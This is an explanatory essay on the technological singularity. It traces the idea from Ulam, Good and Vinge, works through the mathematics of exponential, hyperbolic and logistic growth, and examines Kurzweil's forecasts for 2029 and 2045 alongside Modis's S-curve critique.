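# Kurzweil's Singularity and the Dispute over How Many Singularities Are Near

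## What a singularity is, and which kinds of growth lead to one

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history at which technical change becomes so fast or so deep that earlier trends no longer describe human affairs. Most accounts tie it to machines that surpass human intelligence. In the best-known version, the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil expects human and machine intelligence to merge around 2045 in a single event he calls the Singularity. Some of his critics accept that technology has sped up but deny that any such event follows. Others think something similar has already happened more than once. Much of the dispute is about which growth curve technology, population or economic output follows, and whether that curve levels off, rises forever, or goes to infinity on a particular date.

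### Where the word comes from

The word "singularity" entered the subject through Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of his friend and colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam's sentence does not date the conversation or make clear which of the two men came up with the phrase. Later writers have made the claim stronger. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, writes that von Neumann forecast the singularity's arrival, although Ulam reported only the appearance of approaching one.

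The British statistician I. J. Good introduced intelligent machines, which Ulam's sentence doesn't mention. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, remarked that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the idea the form that people now usually quote. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He also declined to say how the later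 machines would work, since other machines would design them: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to Good's idea. By his own account, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and he put it in print in January 1983 in a short piece for the magazine *Omni*. The passage in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* compares the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. Vinge was complaining partly as a novelist that he could not write an intelligible story set more than a century ahead unless a nuclear war had held back progress in between.

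Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, added a date. Extrapolating from computer hardware, he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open. He thought it might come from artificial intelligence, but also from large networks, close links between people and computers, or improvements to the human brain. He considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Von Neumann, he thought, had only ordinary progress in mind, which would bring no more than a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. If no singularity came, Vinge wrote, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and a golden age would follow that was also the end of progress.

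### Three ideas under one word

By the 1990s, the word "singularity" already had three meanings. One is acceleration, in which change keeps getting faster. Another is a break in history, after which human affairs run on different rules. The third is a limit to prediction, a date beyond which nobody living earlier can foresee what happens. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings in the literature, many of them mixtures of these three.

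Acceleration, a break and a limit to prediction do not always occur together. Money at compound interest accelerates, growing by more each year, without ever reaching a break. A break can also happen when nothing is accelerating. Sandberg gives a simple model in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. One day the machines pass the humans, and the overtaking looks sudden because people are bad at noticing differences between levels of intelligence far below their own. Vinge's reason for the limit to prediction had little to do with speed. He thought the future would be unknowable because something other than human beings would be doing the inventing, and that reason would hold even if it invented slowly.

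The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argued that these ideas support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, someone might extend Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. That prediction contradicts the idea that the future is unpredictable. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion, because minds much faster than ours would have no reason to keep to a timetable set by human engineers. Yudkowsky classes Kurzweil under accelerating change, so the objection applies to any Kurzweilian forecast that extends a smooth curve past that point.

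Mathematicians use the word more narrowly. SF Encyclopedia explains that a singularity in their sense is a point where the graph of an equation veers off towards infinity and stops giving meaningful results. The expression 1/(100 − t) equals 1 when t is 99 and 10 when t is 99.9, and has no value at t = 100. The centre of a black hole is a singularity of this type, since the equations of gravity give it an infinite density. Stephen Hawking, quoted by the Long Now Foundation, added that science loses its ability to predict there, and Vinge borrowed this part of the idea. He told *Wired* in 1995, in an interview archived by Elon University, that he chose the word because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Eden concludes that the metaphor comes from black holes and not from mathematics. That seems right for Vinge but is less convincing for Ulam, a mathematician writing about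 another mathematician in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, where "essential singularity" was a standard technical term.

People regularly confuse the mathematical and historical senses of "singularity", and this leads to misunderstandings of both. A formula for economic output may become infinite in some year, but output itself will not. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a study of how AI might speed up its own development, says that probably no one in the field believes otherwise, and that researchers usually assume the formula stops matching the world some time before that date. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, in a passage that Sandberg quotes, treat such dates as idealisations that foreshadow an abrupt change of regime, like water freezing. On this reading, a mathematical singularity indicates that the pattern of growth must change,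 but not how. Growth may lead to a new kind of society, or it may just slow down.

Infinities are unphysical, but that does not refute the historical claim, because a break in history does not require growth to become infinite. A reader of *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a blog post by the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten, agreed that a literal singularity was unlikely but pointed out that machines could still overtake people and build better machines, whatever the rate of improvement.

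### Four growth curves

Here x is the quantity that grows, whether people, output or computing power per dollar, dx/dt is the amount x gains per year, and k is a constant. Four equations cover nearly everything in the dispute. In all four, x gains more per year as it gets larger, but the strength of this effect differs.

**Exponential growth** follows dx/dt = kx. Each unit of x adds to the total at the same rate, however many units there are, so the percentage growth rate and the doubling time, 0.69/k, are both constant. At 7% a year, x doubles about every ten years.

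**Double exponential growth** follows the equation dx/dt = kx log x. Its percentage rate, k log x, rises exponentially over time. If x starts at 2, it squares at equal intervals, reaching 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests this could happen if x is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of the total, because researchers learn a little from one another. Kurzweil's law includes a "second level" of exponential growth of this type.

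**Hyperbolic growth** follows the equation dx/dt = kx². The percentage growth rate is proportional to x, so something ten times as big grows ten times as fast in percentage terms. If new ideas came from combining old ones in pairs, the stock of ideas might grow this way, since the number of possible pairs rises roughly as the square of the number of ideas. The solution is x = 1/(k(T − t)), where T = 1/(kx₀) and x₀ is the starting value of x. The finite-time singularity is at t = T, where the denominator reaches zero and x becomes infinite.

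**Logistic growth** follows the equation **dx/dt = kx(1 − x/K)**, where K is a ceiling and (1 − x/K) is the fraction of it not yet reached. This fraction starts close to 1, so growth looks exponential at first, and shrinks to 0 as x nears K. The result is an S-curve that is steepest at x = K/2. Sandberg's example is knowledge in a universe that contains a finite number of useful facts, where each discovery makes the next one harder to find.

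Suppose a hyperbola starts in year 0 and has its singularity in year 100. Its value is inversely proportional to the time left, so it doubles whenever the time left halves, which happens in years 50, 75, 87.5 and so on. By year 99 it has grown to a hundred times its starting value. An exponential that also first doubles in year 50 keeps doubling every 50 years for ever, so by year 99 it has not quite quadrupled.

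The table shows how many years each successive doubling takes on each of the four curves. The double exponential starts from 2, and the logistic curve starts from 1% of its ceiling, with the same k as the exponential.

| Curve | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | After that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 years each, for ever |
| Double exponential | 50 | 29 | 21 | 16 | 13 | 11 | ever shorter, with no final date |
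| Hyperbolic | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 1.6 | all the rest within 1.6 years |
| Logistic | 51 | 51 | 53 | 57 | 65 | 96 | never doubles again |

A curve has a singularity when infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, which means that its doubling times add up to a finite number. For a hyperbola with doubling times of 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, the sum is 100. For an exponential, every doubling takes the same time, so the sum has no limit. The doubling times of a double exponential keep shrinking, but only about as fast as the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, whose sum also has no limit. A double exponential can therefore grow faster than every exponential and still be finite on every date.

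*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a general test for a singularity. For any rule dx/dt = f(x), a small gain dx takes time dx/f(x), so reaching infinity takes the integral of 1/f(x) from the starting value x₀ upwards. There is a singularity if that integral is finite and growth never stalls on the way. The integral equals 1/(kx₀), the T above, when f(x) = kx², and it is infinite when f(x) is kx or kx log x.

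Economists often use a more flexible rule, dx/dt = kxʳ, in which any exponent r above 1 produces a singularity, though it may be far off. If x starts at 1 and initially grows at 1% a year, the singularity is 100 years away when r is 2, 1,000 years away when r is 1.1, and 10,000 years away when r is 1.01. Researchers have to estimate r from rough historical data, and small errors can move the date by centuries.

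### What the early part of a curve cannot show

When an S-curve is at 1% of its ceiling, the bracket in the logistic equation equals 0.99, so the curve grows 1% more slowly than a pure exponential, at 6.93% a year instead of 7%. Hardly any economic or technical series is accurate enough to reveal such a small difference. If both curves start at 1% of the ceiling, the exponential is at 11% when the S-curve reaches 10%, and at 99% when the S-curve reaches 50%. The gap is obvious by then, but the fast part of the S-curve is over.

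Nobody can estimate the ceiling from the early data either, because a ceiling ten times as high would give almost the same points. A good exponential fit is therefore poor evidence that growth has no limit. Being sure that a limit exists is also no reason to think it is close.

An exponential and a hyperbola are also hard to tell apart at first. If both start at 100 and initially grow by 1% a year, they reach 110.5 and 111.1 after ten years, and 165 and 200 after fifty. The early part of an S-curve can also be hyperbolic. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that AI capability might follow a hyperbola closely across many orders of magnitude and depart from it only near some upper bound, in which case the hyperbola would still have been a useful model of the growth before that.

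In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil describes a "knee of the curve" at which events "erupt at an increasingly furious pace". TechTalks' *Is it time to retire futurism?* objects that an exponential has no knee, which is mathematically correct. Moving one doubling time along an exponential has the same effect as multiplying the whole curve by two. Every stretch is therefore a scaled copy of any other stretch of the same length, and no point can be singled out as the knee.

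The knee that people see in an exponential curve comes from how the chart is drawn. On a chart 10 centimetres tall, with the latest value at the top, the curve stands at 5 centimetres one doubling earlier, 1.25 centimetres three doublings earlier, and less than 2 millimetres six doublings earlier, where it looks flat. People see a bend three or four doublings before the right-hand edge, wherever that edge is. If something doubles every ten years, its curve seems to turn upwards shortly before 1920 on a chart that ends in 1950, and shortly before 2020 on one that ends in 2050. Anyone who plots an exponential up to a date slightly in the future will therefore see the knee near the present.

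The illusion disappears on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by ten, because the exponential becomes a straight line. Double exponential and hyperbolic growth still bend upwards, and an S-curve bends towards the horizontal. The hyperbola's final date and the S-curve's halfway point stay the same however the curves are drawn, because the equations determine them.

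### How many?

Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas titled a 2011 paper *How many singularities are near and how will they disrupt human history?* Kurzweil expects one, around 2045. Critics who see S-curves everywhere expect none, because they think growth slows as it nears its limits. Others count several. The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that history seems to show a sequence of growth modes, each much faster than the last, and Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* treats farming, industry and the coming "Singularity" as successive jumps. Another view counts one singularity, but holds that its curve has already bent. According to *Singularity as phase transition* (2011), the hyperbola that world population had been following is breaking down long before 2026, mostly because fertility has fallen.

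## Kurzweil's case for a single Singularity around 2045

Kurzweil counts one singularity because he sees everything from the first cells to the microchip as part of a single accelerating process. In his account, biological evolution produced a species that makes tools, and technology then continued evolution by faster means. People have been able to follow this process so far, but he expects that during the Singularity they will no longer be able to unless they merge with their machines.

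Kurzweil's forecasts grew out of his work as an inventor. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he recalls noticing in the 1970s that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, not because engineers can't get them to work. He began charting the progress of processors, memory and communications so that he could design for the parts that would exist when a product was ready. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1989), he predicted that machines would match human intelligence within the first half of the twenty-first century. He gave 2029 as the date for that in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and in the 2005 book he set the Singularity itself at 2045.

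### Six epochs

Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs. Each has its own way of storing and processing information, and each builds on the methods of the one before. In the first, physics and chemistry, information is held in the structure of atoms and molecules. The second began several billion years ago with life, which stores information in DNA. In the third, evolution produced animals with brains that could recognise patterns. Humans had both abstract thought and opposable thumbs, which allowed them to begin the fourth epoch, technology. The Singularity begins with the fifth, in which technology merges with human intelligence. In the sixth, intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganises matter and energy to perform computation.

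Kurzweil cares more about the change of pace than about the list of epochs. The most advanced mammals added about a cubic inch of brain matter every hundred thousand years, while computers in 2005 were doubling their capacity roughly every year. He supports the wider claim of acceleration with a chart of major historical events, but critics dispute how it was constructed. Otherwise, the first four epochs are ordinary natural history described in terms of information, and few people would dispute their order. The last two are forecasts, and the sixth is the less definite. How long it takes depends on whether anything can travel faster than light, which Kurzweil himself calls highly speculative.

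Some earlier breaks in Kurzweil's scheme look as deep as the coming one, since the appearance of brains also changed the rules by which the world runs. But he reserves the word "Singularity" for the fifth epoch, apparently because that is when intelligence gains access to its own design and starts to rewrite it.

### How the acceleration works

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) explains the acceleration as feedback. Each stage of an evolutionary process produces more capable methods, which the next stage uses to progress faster. Kurzweil's favourite example is computers. In a talk for Edge, a website where scientists present their ideas, he said that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and built them with screwdrivers and wire. Fifty years later, he said, designers set some high-level parameters and computers worked out twelve levels of detail underneath.

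Spending creates a second feedback loop, which produces the second level of exponential growth in Kurzweil's law. Once a technology becomes cost-effective, people spend more on improving it. In the 1940s the computer industry consisted of a handful of projects. By 2005, Kurzweil notes, it took in more than a trillion dollars a year, and research budgets had grown to match.

Kurzweil doesn't think any single method can improve forever. Each paradigm follows an S-curve and flattens out as the method exhausts its potential. A different method then takes over and starts its own S-curve from a higher point. The long exponential is made up of these successive S-curves, so Kurzweil can agree with critics that every particular technology hits a limit. The critics' usual example is the rabbits of Australia, which multiplied until food and space ran short. Kurzweil replies that technology instead draws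 on a growing stock of tools from earlier rounds and on the variety that human ingenuity and changing markets supply. Matter and energy do set an upper bound on computation, but he estimates that nobody will come near it this century.

Feedback alone does not determine the growth rate, though. If better tools double an engineer's output but the next improvement is twice as hard to find, progress goes no faster than before. Kurzweil's argument requires each gain in output to exceed the added difficulty, and he expects this to continue because it has happened in the past.

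Another objection is that nobody can predict inventions. Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, concedes this for single projects, companies and technical standards, but compares the overall trend to a gas, which the laws of thermodynamics describe very reliably even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. The comparison makes his case look slightly stronger than it is. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the motion of its molecules, whereas Kurzweil found his smooth curves in past data and has no comparable derivation of why they should stay smooth.

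Kurzweil mostly attributes other experts' disagreement with him to what he calls the "intuitive linear" view, the assumption that progress will continue at its present pace. His best example is the human genome. In 1990, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, so at that pace the job would have taken ten thousand years. If output doubles every year, the job ends in the fourteenth year, and the fifteen-year project did finish slightly early.

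### Five ways of building a computer, and a sixth

Kurzweil's best data are on computing. For the 2001 essay, he plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought, in constant dollars, for 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. On a logarithmic scale, the points curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the end of the century.

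These machines belong to five paradigms. The first was electromechanical calculators of the kind the US Census used in 1890. Relays came next, in the code-breaking machine "Robinson", which Kurzweil credits to Alan Turing. Vacuum tubes followed, in the computer that the broadcaster CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election. Transistors ran the computers of the first space launches, and integrated circuits later replaced individual transistors. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, so on this view the trend began before Moore's law and can continue after it ends.

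Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when the features on a chip would be a few atoms wide. He thought it "obvious" that the sixth paradigm would be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, and he pointed to the brain as a precedent. Its connections are about ten million times slower than electronics, but it has a hundred trillion of them in a small volume, all working at once.

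Five paradigms give only four transitions, a small sample for a law. These transitions show that a successor can arrive before the old method has stalled, but not that one must or that it will arrive on the same schedule.

### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil describes two exponential trends in his books. The general pace of innovation, which he calls the paradigm-shift rate, doubles every ten years, while the power of information technology per dollar doubles about every year. He bases his claim that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress on the ten-year doubling, and the date 2045 on the yearly one.

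A simple calculation reproduces Kurzweil's 20,000 years of progress. One year of progress here means the amount that people made in the year 2000. If the pace doubles every decade, it is 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100. Applying the pace at the end of each decade to the whole decade gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. Using the pace at the start of each decade instead gives half as much, 10,230 years. If the pace rises smoothly, as Kurzweil says it does, the correct total is about 14,800 years.

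Kurzweil's other figures confirm that he counts each decade's progress at the rate reached by the end of that decade. He equates the whole twentieth century with about twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000, which matches 10 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/512). If the rate rises continuously, doubling every decade, the total is about fourteen years. He also describes a Nobel laureate who said that nobody would see self-replicating nanomachines for a hundred years. Kurzweil accepted this as an estimate of the work involved, but said it would take only 25 calendar years. At end-of-decade rates, the first decade supplies 20 years of progress, the second 40, and half of the third another 40, for a total of 100. With a continuously rising rate, the same work takes about thirty years.

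None of this weakens his case much. His claim that the twenty-first century will see about a thousand times as much change as the twentieth holds however the change is counted, because the rate of change doubles ten times between any year and the same year a century later.

The doubling time is a bigger worry. If the pace of progress doubles every fifteen years, the century holds about 2,200 years of progress, and if it doubles every twenty, about 900. Kurzweil takes his ten years from his own models of how quickly one paradigm has followed another, and there is no agreed unit for progress in general. The figure of 20,000 years therefore restates the assumption that the pace doubles every decade and adds no evidence for it.

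### Very fast, but finite

Kurzweil also gives the law a mathematical form. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, V = C₁W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, dW/dt = C₂V. Then dW/dt = C₁C₂W, which is plain exponential growth.

He then lets N, the amount people spend on computation, grow exponentially as well. Knowledge now grows with the total amount of computing, so that dW/dt = C₂NV = C₁C₂NW. The percentage growth rate of knowledge is C₁C₂N, and since N rises exponentially, so does the rate. That makes the growth double exponential. (The last formula in the essay has a slip in it. As printed, its exponent rises only with the square of time, which is slower than double exponential growth, but the equations before it do lead where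 he says they do.)

The second level of growth in this model comes entirely from an outside factor, people's willingness to spend ever more. If spending levels off, N becomes constant and the law becomes an ordinary exponential. Spending on computers can outgrow the rest of the economy for decades but not forever, so Kurzweil needs either accelerating economic growth or a Singularity that arrives before growth in spending has to slow.

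Kurzweil fitted a double exponential curve to the twentieth-century machines. Its doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to a little over two years in 1950 and fourteen months in 2000. If the curve is extended to 2045, the doubling time falls to eight months.

Kurzweil discussed this mathematics with Vinge and with the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose *Mind Children* (1988) had reached similar conclusions about machine intelligence. He preferred double exponential growth and doubted that anything becomes infinite, but his own model comes closer to an infinity than this suggests. He calls the assumption that computing power (V) is proportional to knowledge (W) conservative, because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. If each new piece of knowledge multiplies power by the same factor, then V = eᵂ. Leaving out the constants, dW/dt = V, so dV/dt = V². The solution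 is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity in finite time even if spending never grows. Whether the curve is very steep or infinite therefore depends on how much a new idea adds to existing ones, which price data for 49 machines can't determine.

In his books, Kurzweil consistently describes the growth as finite. He writes that growth rates before the middle of the century "will still be finite" but so extreme that they appear to tear the fabric of history, at least to "unenhanced biological humanity". People who have merged with the technology would change as fast as everything else and might see no break. His Singularity is a break for an observer with an ordinary brain, which is closer to Vinge's limit to prediction than to a mathematical infinity.

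### How he gets to 2045

Kurzweil bases the date on a comparison between computers and brains. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs his argument from the 2005 book. The argument relies on orders of magnitude and measures computation in calculations per second.

| Quantity | Kurzweil's figure | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
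| Yearly spending on computation, 2005 | over $10¹¹ | data |
| Yearly spending by 2030 | $10¹² | extrapolation |
| Computation that $1,000 buys, early 2030s | 10¹⁷ | extrapolation |
| New computation per year, early 2030s | 10²⁶ | arithmetic |
| One human brain | 10¹⁶ | estimate |
| All human brains | 10²⁶ | that estimate times ten billion people |
| Computation that $1,000 buys, mid-2040s | 10²⁶ | extrapolation |
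| New computation per year, mid-2040s | 10³⁵ | arithmetic |
| Ratio of new machine computation to all human brains | 10⁹ | arithmetic |
| A ratio of 10⁹ amounts to a Singularity | | judgement |

Kurzweil projects that $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. At that rate, a year's spending of a trillion dollars would buy 10²⁶, which matches the capacity of the whole human race. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone would buy that much, so a trillion dollars would buy a billion times the capacity of the human race.

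Only the spending in 2005 and the past price of computing are data. Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power in 2001 by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. By 2005 he had rounded this to 10¹⁶ and acknowledged that some estimates were a hundred times lower. He is right that this hardly matters to the date, because a hundredfold error moves the crossing point by less than seven years if computing power doubles every year.

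The speed of growth matters far more. For the computation that $1,000 buys to rise from 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s, it must double thirty times in about thirteen years, or about once every five months. Kurzweil was reporting one doubling a year. His range for new computation in the early 2030s runs up to 10²⁹, however, which implies 10²⁰ for $1,000 and leaves twenty doublings of about eight months each, roughly the pace of his fitted curve. With yearly doubling, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ in the early 2050s at best and the early 2060s at worst. The date 2045 therefore needs the second level of exponential growth as well as the first.

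The last row contains a judgement, and AI Impacts find it unclear why the Singularity should wait for a ratio of a billion. Kurzweil says that human intelligence won't yet have expanded profoundly enough by the early 2030s, but a world that each year builds machines with the capacity of all living brains would already be strange. The strongest point in his favour is that the threshold makes little difference on a curve this steep. At eight months per doubling, a threshold a thousand times higher or lower moves the date by only seven years.

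AI Impacts also point out that the calculation compares living brains with the machines built in one year, rather than with all the machines in use. The difference is minor if computers last only a few years. A harder problem is that computing capacity isn't intelligence. Kurzweil agrees that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient", and expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. The resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, researchers had working models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and he thought they would have models of all of them by the mid-2020s. The table has no row for software, and AI Impacts object that he never measures its progress against that of hardware, or in years, so his argument doesn't show that the two will arrive together.

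### Why 2029 and 2045 are different dates

Kurzweil forecasts human-level AI for 2029 and the Singularity for 2045, but press reports often don't distinguish clearly between the two. In *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*, a page from his press archive, he defines 2029 as the year an AI passes a valid Turing test, meaning that judges who converse with it by text can't tell it from a person. In 2045, he predicts, people will multiply their effective intelligence by merging with the machines they have made. He calls human-level machines, and even nanorobots in the brain, "just the precursor" to the Singularity.

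Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, under rules he considers much harder than those of other versions of the test. He also notes that a machine able to pass would already surpass people in most fields and would have to hide this, since instantly answering any mathematical problem would give it away.

Sixteen years is a long wait if Good was right about the intelligence explosion. Kurzweil accepts Good's loop of self-improvement. He writes that a machine with human abilities, which can copy its skills to other machines, read everything on the internet and improve its own design, will "necessarily soar past" the human level. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, so that a year is like a millennium to them. At a million times the speed, an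 hour would bring a century of progress. It is hard to see why such scientists would need eight months to double the power of a computer.

Kurzweil answers that the curve already includes the loop of self-improvement. Critics had told him that the acceleration must stop once it becomes too fast for people to manage. He replies that machine intelligence takes over the work at about that point, which "will enable the trend to continue". He therefore expects self-improving machines to sustain the old trend, whereas Good expected them to break it. This mechanism does not resolve Yudkowsky's objection about timetables set by human engineers. If the objection holds, the Singularity should follow soon after 2029 rather than in 2045.

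The later date makes more sense as a forecast about people, because Kurzweil's Singularity is a merger of humans and computers. That merger requires technology that can connect a brain to a computer, no matter how capable computers have become.

### Bodies, lifespans and minds

He expects the body to change first. In 2005 he described three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (by which he meant human-level AI). Genetics would let doctors switch off harmful genes and grow rejuvenated tissue from a patient's own skin cells. Nanotechnology would provide nanobots, robots the size of blood cells that would destroy pathogens, correct errors in DNA and reverse ageing. He cited a design by the nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas for robotic red blood cells, and said that someone who replaced a tenth of their red blood cells with these could sit at the bottom of a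 pool for four hours without taking a breath. Other nanobots would deliver nutrients straight to the blood, and people would keep the stomach and gut for the pleasure of eating.

Kurzweil's claim about lifespans is more careful than its reputation suggests. He writes that people "will be able to live as long as we want", and adds that this isn't the same as living for ever. His plan includes backing up the brain by having nanobots in the capillaries scan it from inside. Engineers could later recreate it, preferably in a medium faster than neurons. Growth curves can't settle whether the copy would be the same person, because that is a question about identity.

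Kurzweil's case centers on changes to the mind. Nanobots would interact with neurons to produce virtual reality from within the nervous system, in which people could take on other bodies, or have a partner choose one for them. They would also connect brains to one another and to machine intelligence. Kurzweil expects the machine part to take over because biological intelligence stays fixed while the nonbiological part doubles every year, so it eventually makes up nearly all of the total, however small its initial share. He put the tipping point in the 2030s, and by the end of the century he expects the nonbiological part to be "trillions of trillions" of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence.

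Kurzweil insists that the result will still be human, because human civilisation will have produced it and because he believes going beyond limits defines the species. He expects the new intelligences to be devoted servants to people who refuse enhancement, and to need only a trivial part of their capacity to look after them. Unlike his claims about chips, this hope about the intelligences' motives gets no support from the law of accelerating returns.

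Kurzweil expects both abundance and danger. Cheap molecular manufacturing would end poverty and clean up pollution, but the tools that cure disease would also let a terrorist design a virus. He opposes giving up these technologies because he thinks a ban would drive the work underground and leave responsible scientists without the means of defence.

### What the 2024 book changed

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps both dates from the earlier book, including 2045 for the Singularity. "So we have kept on schedule for the Singularity", he writes. However, several of the numbers behind the dates have changed.

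The most important change is in the doubling time. In 2005 Kurzweil said that the power of information technology was doubling about every year and that the rate was still rising. In his 2024 book, he says that computing power per dollar doubles about every sixteen months. He also reports that a dollar buys 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, which implies the same rate. The curve he fitted in 2001 implied a doubling time below eleven months by 2023. His new chart, which runs from 1939 to 2023, shows what he now calls "a roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, whereas the old one curved upwards. In remarks collected on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*, which covers 2022 to 2025, he puts the total gain since 1939 at 75 quadrillion-fold. That is 56 doublings in 84 years, or one every eighteen months, which is hardly different from the recent pace. If growth were doubly exponential,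 the doubling time should be much shorter by now.

If each doubling takes sixteen months, Kurzweil's 2005 derivation no longer gives 2045. It needs twenty to thirty doublings after the early 2030s, which would take 27 to 40 years and put the billionfold ratio at around 2060 to 2070.

Kurzweil has also lowered the multiple from a billion, and now says that people will extend their minds "many millions-fold by 2045". This fits his other numbers. He expects the nonbiological part of the mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part when the two first connect in the 2030s, and ten doublings of sixteen months each turn thousands into millions in about thirteen years. The old and new multiples don't measure quite the same thing, since the billion in the 2005 book compared a year's new machines with the whole human race, and the millions describe the growth of a person's own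 mind. Still, growth has been slower than the derivation assumed, and Kurzweil can keep the date because less now has to happen by then.

Kurzweil has also changed his account of how the Singularity will arrive. In the 2005 book he expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s, and in the 2024 book he moves this to the 2030s. The later book's central image is a link between the upper layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles abstract thought, and layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. The fifth epoch now begins when AI passes the Turing test in 2029, so the Singularity of 2045 falls well within it. Kurzweil credits the recent progress of AI to new algorithms and large amounts of data, whereas his earlier argument relied on brain scans. He also writes that the early 2020s brought "the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve", although in the 2005 book he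 had placed this knee of the curve at around 2005. The apparent knee of any exponential chart shifts in this way with the date of the chart.

The tone is more urgent, and darker in places. Kurzweil expects automation to hurt many workers, and says that if people fail to meet the challenges of the 2030s, "our very survival is in question". He also stresses that "singularity" is a metaphor for the inability of present minds to grasp the change. He told the NZ Herald that "we can't anticipate" what a system millions of times more powerful than the brain will do, which is in tension with his several books of detailed forecasts. Since 2001, he has replied that humans can think abstractly well enough to make some meaningful statements about what follows the Singularity.

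In September 2026, the Hungarian news site ma.hu reported in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* that Kurzweil still stood by 2029 and 2045, and by a millionfold increase in intelligence. The Romanian agency Mediafax, in *„Profetul" singularității*, describes the steps he expects: digital copies of particular people, with their memories and personality traits, towards the end of the 2020s; brain interfaces and nanobots in the 2030s; and redesigned bodies in the 2040s and 2050s. According to ma.hu, he also expects "longevity escape velocity" in the early 2030s, the point at which medicine adds at least a year of life expectancy for every year that passes, although people could still die in accidents.

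## The case that growth levels off and no singularity comes

Kurzweil and his sceptics agree that every individual technology levels off, but they disagree about the series of technologies as a whole. Kurzweil expects a new technology to take over each time one levels off, at least until the Singularity. Some sceptics think the series must level off too. Others say he has measured the wrong thing or mistaken a trend for a law.

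### A ceiling over the ceilings

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, makes the most general objection. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2005) accuses Kurzweil of "para-science" that neglects natural laws and uncertainties. The law he had in mind is the logistic equation, which he applies well beyond biology. A new product, for example, sells faster and faster until it runs out of buyers. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) concludes that every exponential in nature is the start of an S-curve.

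Modis's best evidence is his forecast of AIDS deaths in the United States. In the late 1980s AIDS was causing a rapidly growing share of American deaths, and some people feared for humanity's survival. Modis fitted an S-curve to the data up to 1988 and got a ceiling of 2.3% of all deaths, with growth almost complete by 1994. The later figures stayed close to his curve and levelled off by about 1995. Cumulative American oil production shows the same pattern over a longer period. An exponential fits it about as well as an S-curve from 1859 to 1951, but fits worse and worse after that.

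Modis uses cases like these to derive a rule about how much growth is left. He argues that nothing can seriously affect society before it has reached about a tenth of its ceiling, just as a rabbit can still eat a tree that is less than a tenth of its full height. By this rule, if computers are already changing society, they can grow by at most a factor of about fourteen. He expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow by no more than another factor of eight and to reach its ceiling by the late 2020s.

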